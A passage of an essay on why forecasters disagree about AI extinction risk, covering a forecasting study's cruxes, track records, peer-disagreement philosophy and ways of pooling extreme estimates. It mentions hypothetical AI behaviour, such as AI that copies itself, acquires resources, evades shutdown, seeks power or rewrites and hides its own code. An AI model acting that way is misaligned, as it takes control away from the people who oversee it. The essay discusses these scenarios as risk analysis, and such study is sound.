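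The sceptics expected about four centuries or more to pass between AI that can do most mental work and AI that runs the world. They argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also thought society might hold powerful AI back. Their median chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely was 20.4%, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

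This helps to explain how two people can agree on nearly every forecast about what AI will be able to do and still disagree widely about the chance of extinction. It also means that a sceptic's 0.12% combines an estimate of what would follow if superintelligence arrived soon with a belief that it probably won't.

### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and more careful ones on four. For each crux, they estimated how likely the event in question was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if it happened.

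Rosenberg and colleagues then paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, giving 121 pairs, and calculated how much each pair's disagreement would be expected to narrow or widen once they learned the answer to a question. The table shows the result for the median pair. All but one of the questions are about events by 2030.

| Question | Expected change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Do independent evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | Narrows by 5.4% |
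| Do major powers declare war on each other for at least a year? | Narrows by 2.1% |
| Do developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power? | Narrows by 2.0% |
| Does the computing power needed for top performance in a major area of AI fall 100-fold within a month? | Narrows by 1.4% |
| Does AI solve novel mathematical problems? | Widens by 1.6% |
| Do experts agree on a theoretical solution to making AI safe? | Widens by 2.0% |
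| Does the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070? | Widens by 5.3% |
| Do at least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | Widens by 10.3% |

You can't add up the figures to see how much the whole list would explain, because they come from different pairs and many of the questions overlap. Six other questions made no difference to the median person in either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US would require testing of AI before deployment.

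The best crux was whether evaluators such as the nonprofit METR would find dangerous abilities in AI by the end of 2030. A sceptic called Blake in the study gave a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe, and Yael, in the concerned group, gave 22.9%. If evaluators found such abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so they would disagree more. If evaluators didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4%. Both thought this second result more likely, so on average they could expect their gap to shrink, but only by about one percentage point.

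The question about safety researchers has the opposite effect. Riley, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 30%, would drop to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who puts it at one in a billion, wouldn't change her estimate either way. Both expected that the researchers wouldn't halve their estimates, so they could expect to end up further apart. Christiano is one of the five researchers, and his warning in Toronto gives little reason to think he will soon halve his estimate.

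For each group, the most informative question about events by 2030 was about a change of mind on its own side. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. For the concerned group, it was whether the five researchers would change their minds, which would leave the median sceptic's estimate unchanged. One sceptic explained that these researchers think so differently that if they "don't convince me now", a later change of mind might not be a reason to follow them.

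Arithmetic partly explains why the expected changes are small. Your present credence should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely each is. So if you are at 0.1%, you can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later being at 1% or higher. A sceptic could still change her mind a great deal in response to something she thinks unlikely. But if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic would still put the chance of existential catastrophe at only 1.3%.

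### Two ways to count the steps

The groups also started from different assumptions about the world. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, killing everyone is very hard, and theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones extinct, and they were more willing to trust arguments with several steps. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, likewise traces the dispute over existential risk mostly to different beliefs about cause and effect rather than different values.

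Yet both groups made the same kind of argument. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the concerned group said that many things would have to go right for it to survive.

Someone can reach a very low or very high estimate of extinction without being confident about any single step. Suppose that extinction requires ten things to happen, and that each has an even chance regardless of the others. The chance of extinction is then about 0.1%, which was the sceptics' median. If survival instead requires ten such things, the chance of extinction is about 99.9%, which was Yampolskiy's figure in 2024.

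Both calculations are fragile because the steps aren't independent. An AI that can evade shutdown is probably also good at acquiring weapons, so one failure makes the next more likely. Successes are linked too, since a government that takes one danger from AI seriously will probably notice others. These connections make both figures less extreme. A failed step also may not be final, so a sceptic has to consider that an AI might try again, and someone who puts the risk at 99% has to consider that people might recover from a mistake.

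### Whose forecasts have been accurate

Nobody can check an estimate for 2100 yet, but some questions from the 2022 tournament have been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

Superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while domain experts gave them 24.6%. Three of the measures were scores on standard tests of language models. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

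The experts' advantage didn't extend to technology in general. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts more so. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. So experts may have done better on AI partly because they expect fast progress in whatever they study, which happened to be right for AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both were no more accurate than a simple prediction that nothing would change.

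Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, reached a similar verdict on more recent forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd thinks you would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

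Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he joined a panel that makes predictions about AI for the Forecasting Research Institute, and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI had reached 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

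This weakens some reasons for a low estimate more than others. Several sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had argued that highly capable AI would be harder to build and take longer than experts thought. That argument now looks much weaker. But test scores give little evidence about whether AI would try to kill people, whether it could reach everyone, or whether governments would respond in time. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now, which fits the sceptics' view that the world is slow to adopt new technology.

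Even the concerned group's estimates of the risk depended little on whether AI succeeded in mathematics, so a surprise about what AI can do need not change a forecaster's view of how dangerous it is. In 2023 the group's median estimate of existential catastrophe was 20% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' median estimates were 0.12% and 0.10%. The sceptics also thought such success more likely, giving it a 20% chance compared with the concerned group's 10%.

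The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who forecast well in the short run tend to hold a particular view of extinction. It divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared their estimates of the long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were close to zero, and none were statistically significant.

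The test would probably have missed a weak connection, because most of the 172 questions were still open, many of the settled ones had nothing to do with AI, and the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

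Even a clear winner on those questions would have shown skill at forecasting over eight years, not eight decades. Most research on forecasting covers predictions of up to two years. In one large competition that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question was open for 214 days.

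## Whether the gap over AI extinction resembles the restaurant bill

Nobody's track record yet shows who is right about extinction, so people at opposite ends of the range of estimates have to judge each other's figures in some other way. They may dismiss a figure that is like a $450 share of the bill, but one that is like a $45 share should make them less sure of their own.

Some of the gap disappears once people answer the same question. So suppose two people estimate the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct by 2100, with no conditions attached, and one says 99% and the other 0.01%.

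### The case each side can make

*Why They Disagree* lists the premises of the arguments LeCun and Yampolskiy made on Lex Fridman's podcast. The researchers used language models to extract the premises, and two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

LeCun argued that people overstate the catastrophic risks, which can be managed through gradual development and countermeasures. In his view, an AI that tried to manipulate you would have to get past your own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would block the attempt the way a spam filter blocks spam. He argued that throughout history new technologies have led to countermeasures, with each side continually adapting to the other. He added that breakthroughs in AI spread quickly through the industry, so nobody would gain a lasting, decisive advantage.

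If you find this convincing, a 99% estimate of the chance of extinction looks like a $450 answer. Anyone who gives it seems to have overlooked the obvious fact that people notice dangers and respond to them.

Yampolskiy argued that keeping a superintelligence under control forever is like building a perpetual motion machine. AI systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and come into contact with malicious people. To guarantee safety, someone would have to write the most complex software ever made and keep it free of bugs for a century or more. Mathematical proofs about software can approach certainty but never reach it, especially for a program that rewrites itself and can store parts of its code elsewhere. People recover from cybersecurity failures, but they could not recover from extinction.

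From this point of view, 0.01% is the absurd answer. You don't need to study the drawings of a perpetual motion machine to know that it won't work, and someone who puts the risk at 0.01% similarly seems to be promising something that no engineer has ever delivered.

The disagreement between the two sides is more than a misunderstanding. The researchers paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers, and found that 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. The figure was 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology, and both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

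### Comparing the disagreements

| | $43 and $45 | $43 and $450 | 99% and 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, very reliable check | None | The total on the bill | None so far |
| How often peers differ this much | Occasionally | Almost never | Often |
| Likely cause | A slip in arithmetic | A skipped check, a joke or drink | An ordinary mistake in judging evidence |
| Who finds the other answer absurd | Neither person | Usually one person | Often both |
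| Other disputes tied up with it | None | None | Many |

Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion is the closest thing in this dispute to the total on the bill. But you can dismiss a perpetual motion machine without examining it only because physicists have repeatedly tested the laws it would break. Nobody has established a comparable law about controlling AI, and *Why They Disagree* classes the comparison as a definition, not a fact. The comparison also supports a weaker conclusion than a 99% chance of extinction, because a disaster can be unlikely even if you can't guarantee it will never happen, as with dying in a car accident.

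LeCun's appeal to history has a different weakness. Any technology he could cite must have left people alive to develop countermeasures, or nobody would be here to cite it. Even without that problem, the record is too short to support an estimate of 0.01%. To be 95% sure from experience alone that fewer than one technology in 10,000 permanently escapes control, you would need a record of about 30,000 comparable technologies, none of which had done so.

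A friend who said $450 would probably withdraw it as soon as you pointed to the total. But the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study heard each other's best arguments for eight weeks and hardly changed their forecasts. So you can't explain the other side's figure the way Christensen first explained the $450, by saying that they skipped a step. Kelly would rightly reply that a good check doesn't have to convince the other person. It does have to be reliable, though, and neither of these arguments has a record of reliability like that of comparing a share with a total.

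Vavova would ask whether you should have expected such a disagreement. Friends splitting a bill almost never differ by hundreds of dollars, but forecasters of extinction often differ by a factor of thousands. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites research by Field that found two camps among AI experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. An extreme estimate from someone in either camp doesn't indicate that anything is wrong with them.

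Field also found that experts disagree partly because some have had more exposure than others to the main ideas in AI safety. This could be a reason to favor the better-informed side, just as Fumerton trusts himself over people who haven't worked through the game-show puzzle. But people who find the ideas convincing are more likely to keep reading about them, so exposure may be partly a result of concern. A lack of exposure also can't explain the estimates of sceptics who had spent 80 hours on the subject.

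Most of the likely mistakes are ordinary, such as treating connected steps as independent, picking the wrong historical precedent, or trusting an argument because one's friends do. Sober and sincere people often make them, so knowing that you are sober and sincere gives you almost no advantage here.

Christensen explains why you may hold firm when a friend denies that 2+2=4, but he adds that there is no reason to think this permission will "bleed over into the controversial cases" that make disagreement seem an urgent problem.

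People at both ends may also find the other figure absurd. In Elga's version of this case, the friends could check how their past disputes turned out, but nobody has settled a dispute about human extinction. Without such a record, your sense of absurdity gives you no more reason to favor your figure than the other person's gives them to favor theirs.

The best argument for holding firm comes from Elga's example of Ann and Beth. The two sides of the AI debate also disagree about how quickly the world changes, how far to trust arguments with many steps, and how well governments would respond to danger. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 99% may therefore expect a person with a sceptic's outlook to be wrong about it, even before hearing that person's estimate. If so, she doesn't regard the sceptic as a peer on the question, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to give the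 two estimates equal weight.

Elga accepts that his view in practice means deferring most to people who already agree with you on related matters. He considers the objection that this policy is ostrich-like, and replies that you must still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind. He adds that people don't agree with their own circle about everything, so you will often have to give some weight to people outside it. The forecasters in the institute's study fit his description, since each group expected to learn most if people on its own side changed their minds.

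However, LeCun and Yampolskiy have more common ground than Ann and Beth. They agree about present facts, and each could judge the other by his predictions of what AI will be able to do next year. Such predictions are weak evidence about extinction, but they don't depend on the answer to the disputed question. Both sides also recognise the credentials of most people in the field.

On most of these points, the dispute is closer to the disagreement over $45 than the one over $450. But you have much weaker evidence than in either restaurant case about whether the other person is your peer.

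### What the four explanations imply

Lackey's view gives neither person permission to hold firm, because being rested and sincere doesn't rule out a bad historical analogy.

Christensen thinks each researcher should move toward the other's estimate to the extent that they have reason, independent of the dispute, to think the other is as well informed and reasons as well. Two established AI researchers have good reason to think this of each other. Under Elga's formula, each might revise less, because they can take into account what they think of the other's views on related questions.

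Kelly's view is the most favorable to a person who has judged the evidence correctly. If the evidence supports 99%, someone who recognises this may stay well above the midpoint after meeting one person at 0.01%. But she also has to give some weight to the opinions of everyone else who has studied the question, even though not all of those opinions are independent, and most of them are far from 99%.

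According to Vavova, people who are already suitably humble about a difficult question learn nothing new from finding that others disagree. The evidence about extinction from AI is extremely unclear, so on her view neither person should have been so confident even before learning of the disagreement. A forecaster who gives 10% because she has already allowed for the sceptics and the pessimists can meet either without changing her estimate. The same is true of someone at 99% or 0.01% only if that figure already allows for everyone who disagrees, and it is hard to see how it could.

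### Pooling two extreme estimates

In the restaurant case, dropping to equal confidence in $43 and $45 gives you no reason to believe $44. But dropping to equal confidence in two probabilities does produce a figure in between. If you think the evidence is equally likely to support a 99% or a 0.01% chance of extinction, your own credence in extinction should be the average, about 49.5%.

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, describes a case where averaging looks right. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After a long discussion, Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. Oliver, who knows nothing about the tree except these two opinions, should say 60%, the average. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should also say 60%, since they know as well as Oliver does that neither is the better judge.

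Another rule takes the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which is the square root of their product. Odds are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A probability of 99% is odds of 99 to 1 in favor, and 0.01% is odds of 9,999 to 1 against. Their geometric mean is about 10 to 1 against, or 9%.

The two rules nearly agree about Adam and Beatrice, but they can disagree enormously when the estimates are extreme.

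| Estimates | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 60% | 62% |
| 99% and 0.01% | 49.5% | 9% |
| 99% and one in a billion | 49.5% | 0.03% |
| 99.999999% and 0.01% | 50% | 99% |
| 99%, 0.01% and ten estimates of 5% | 12% | 5.5% |

The plain average barely changes when an estimate of one in 10,000 is replaced by one in a billion, though these are very different opinions. The geometric mean is too sensitive to such differences. Someone can move the result almost anywhere by adding zeros or nines that reflect only how sure they feel. TechRadar's figure of 99.999999% for Yampolskiy would almost completely outweigh an estimate of 0.01%. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives LeCun's estimate as 0%, and a single 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else thinks.

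Another problem with averaging is that the result depends on whether the two people average before or after taking new evidence into account, which shouldn't matter. Suppose both learn something that is ten times as likely if humanity is going to survive. If they average first, they end up at about a 9% chance of extinction. If each takes the evidence into account first, they reach 91% and 0.001%, which average 45%. With the geometric mean, they reach about 1% in either order.

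Both rules fail in an example that Lewis takes from Hal Finney. Someone flips two coins out of sight, tells you that the first landed heads, and tells another person that the second did. You each say that the chance of two heads is one half. Either rule would keep your estimate at one half, but you should now both be certain of two heads, because anyone told that a coin had landed tails would have said zero. The right conclusion depends on why people gave their figures, which a formula that uses only the figures can't take into account.

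Lewis concedes in a note that plain averaging doesn't quite work as a general rule, but expects a better one to give much the same results. That is plausible for estimates of 80% and 40%, but for 99% and 0.01%, the choice of rule changes the answer from about one in two to about one in eleven.

Whom you include matters more. Once ten colleagues at 5% join the two extremes, the rules give 12% and 5.5%, both far from 99% and 0.01%. Elga thinks that if 99 people you regard as peers have independently assessed a question, their opinions should swamp yours. He admits this is a little odd but thinks we should learn to live with it.

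### The chance that the argument is flawed

A person at either extreme also has a reason to be less confident that doesn't depend on anyone's disagreement. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. To get the overall chance, you also have to consider what happens if it isn't:

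*chance of catastrophe = (chance the argument is sound × chance of catastrophe if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × chance of catastrophe if it is flawed)*

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe happened, a mistake in the report would be a far better explanation than such an unlikely event.

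Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Studies suggest that hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

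An argument can go wrong in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in its calculations. In the ten-step arguments about AI, for example, the calculation is correct, but the model is wrong if the steps are connected. If you are 95% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model assuming the theory is right, and 99.9% sure of the calculation, you should think there is about a 10% chance that something is wrong.

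Mistakes can also go unnoticed in unstated premises. In *Why They Disagree*, 76% of speakers' conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left about a third of their premises about cause and effect unstated, and the dispute over extinction largely depends on premises of that kind.

The point applies to both very low and very high estimates. Ord and colleagues focus on very low ones, but they note that doubts about an argument for a very high estimate should lower that estimate. The inputs in this table are illustrative.

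| Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.0145% |
| 99% | 10% | 20% | 91% |
| 99% | 10% | 90% | 98% |

If the sceptic puts the risk at 10% should her argument be flawed, her estimate rises about fiftyfold, from 0.01% to 0.5%. Nearly all of the new figure comes from the possibility of a mistake. To stay near 0.01%, she would have to think the chance of a flaw was well below one in 1,000. The pessimist's estimate falls only eight percentage points, but the chance of survival rises ninefold, from 1% to 9%. Pooling the revised figures gives 46% by the plain average and 19% by the geometric mean, so the choice of pooling method matters less than before.

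Either person could resist by disputing how much risk remains if their own argument is flawed. A sceptic may say that even if her argument fails, killing everyone is so hard that the risk is only 0.1%. A pessimist may say that even if his fails, humanity would probably lose control of a more intelligent species, so the risk is 90%. Ord and colleagues would accept this kind of reply if it is an independent argument, because two independent arguments are less likely to fail together. But if it relies on the same assumption as the first argument, the same mistake could undermine both. For example, people who think the world changes slowly may use that assumption to reach their estimate and again to defend it.

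This method also can't show that a risk is high. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies it to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. One physicist had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper suggests that the safety assessment had something like a one in ten or one in 100 chance of being wrong, and that this chance accounts for most of the upper bound on the risk. The actual risk could be far below that bound. If the chance of disaster were one in a million even if the assessment was wrong, the overall risk would be between one in ten million and one in 100 million, which is vastly higher than 10⁻⁴⁰ but still very small.

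Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed barely affects moderate estimates. Ord and colleagues give the example of a change from 10% to 10.001%, and someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% would usually have little to correct. Someone who puts it at 99.99% has much more to correct. If the chance of survival would be 80% were her argument flawed, she can keep her estimate only if she thinks the chance of a flaw is less than one in 8,000.

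### The dispute over epistemic modesty

So far, both people have kept their own arguments and lowered their confidence in them. Lewis goes much further. He thinks that on almost any question, your own conviction should count for no more than any one peer's, and for much less than an expert's. If your brain is a sundial and the expert's is an atomic clock, he says, you should go by the expert's time. Yudkowsky attacked this way of thinking in his 2017 book, *Inadequate Equilibria*.

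Lewis argues that when you give your own view extra weight, you count the same evidence twice. Adam's 80% already reflects everything he noticed about the leaves. If he averages it with Beatrice's 40% and then moves back up because the leaves look convincing, he counts the leaves twice. Someone who knows that Adam and Beatrice are equals could make money by betting against whichever of them refused to average their estimates.

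Yudkowsky replies that a good reasoner uses all the evidence about how reliable she is, including whatever distinguishes her from other people. He thinks modesty amounts to putting yourself in a very broad class, such as people who think they reason well, and assuming you are only as reliable as its average member. By the same rule, if a third of the times people think they are awake occur in dreams, you would have to believe there is a one-in-three chance that you are dreaming now. Yudkowsky thinks you can tell that you are awake, even though dreamers often wrongly think they are.

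He is right about dreaming, and conciliationists can agree with him. Independence lets you use facts about how you reached an opinion, and the wealth of detail in waking experience is one such fact. But the example doesn't help someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 99% or 0.01%, unless she can point to something that makes her more reliable about extinction than the people at the other extreme.

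Lewis says that critics of experts often fail to answer "How are you better?" Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 99% might dismiss AI developers because they profit from AI. But industry leaders such as Musk and Amodei have given fairly high estimates, which you would not expect if money simply led people to deny the danger. And if developers can be biased by their salaries, safety researchers can be biased by having spent their careers warning about AI. Lewis adds that experts may still be more reliable than you even if they have a bias that you don't.

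Yudkowsky once asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God, since most people do. The man answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky took this as an admission that people sometimes have to trust their own reasoning against the majority. Lewis has a better answer. He puts the probability that God exists at about 10%. He largely ignores the number of believers, because they didn't reach their belief independently, and gives more weight to well-informed people, who tend to be atheists. He puts the chance that anyone has achieved cold fusion at about one in 100,000, because scientists overwhelmingly reject it. So his view allows extreme estimates when the best-placed people nearly agree, but they are not that close to agreement about extinction from AI.

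Lewis finds it harder to say who the best-placed people are. In the early 1940s, most experts on explosives would have denied that anyone could soon build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. A person asking about AI faces a similar choice between AI researchers, safety researchers and superforecasters. Lewis admits that choosing between such groups involves thinking about the question itself. He suggests checking whether the groups have talked and, if so, which changed its mind. In the institute's eight-week study, neither group changed its mind much. When experts disagree and you can't tell which to trust, Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer.

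Yudkowsky says he would take modesty seriously if its defenders outperformed everyone else. Lewis applies the same test to people known for being right when the experts are wrong, and thinks that even for the best of them, most of their boldest claims are wrong. He compares them to venture capitalists, who can do well overall even though most of their investments fail. Neither writer offers a systematic comparison, and nobody can make one for predictions of human extinction.

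The two are closer in practice than this suggests. Yudkowsky once spent about two months writing a lesson on how to abandon failing projects, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to improvise one and see what happened. The lesson failed, and he became much slower to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. In the book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he calls both modesty and immodesty bad rules of thumb, because people who use them to correct a real fault tend to overcorrect. Lewis posted his essay on the forum LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, and a commenter there warned readers not to assume that Yudkowsky was attacking only this strong version of modesty.

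A comment on *in defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a summary of the essay, repeats a familiar objection to the equal weight view by asking what a modest person should do if experts on reasoning reject strong modesty. Lewis had already admitted that most of them seem to, and proposed being modest about everything except modesty itself. He called this inelegant, and it is, because anyone could exempt their favorite principle in the same way. But a problem with applying the rule to itself doesn't show that it gives bad advice about AI.

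*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* makes much the same point as Kelly, that a sceptic could leave you with almost no beliefs if you had to convince everyone who disagreed. But under Lewis's rule, you would weigh the sceptic's opinion according to how reliable the sceptic is, and against everyone else's, without having to convince anyone.

*Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* sets a standard for changing its author's mind about AI. An argument must come with a convincing explanation of why all the experts on the other side haven't properly considered it. Neither LeCun's side nor Yampolskiy's has clearly met that standard, and both sides can equally say that the other starts from mistaken assumptions about the world.

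If everyone followed Lewis's advice, people might stop examining the arguments and copy one another. To avoid this, Lewis distinguishes your credence by your own lights, which is based on your reading of the arguments, from your credence all things considered, which also takes account of what other people think. He wants people to publish their credence by their own lights, because otherwise some opinions count more than once. Suppose Beatrice has already moved from 40% to 60% because of Adam's 80%, and Charlie then arrives at 40% on his own. If Charlie averages his figure with theirs, he gets 60%. If Beatrice had reported her original 40%, he would have got about 53%.

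Published estimates of extinction risk rarely come with a label for the kind of credence they express. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives Hinton's figure as about 50%, while Fortune reported 10% to 20%. Without that label, nobody can tell whether the two figures conflict or how to combine them with anyone else's. Someone at 99% or 0.01% could also use the distinction to keep defending that figure as their own reading of the arguments, while basing their decisions on a less extreme one.
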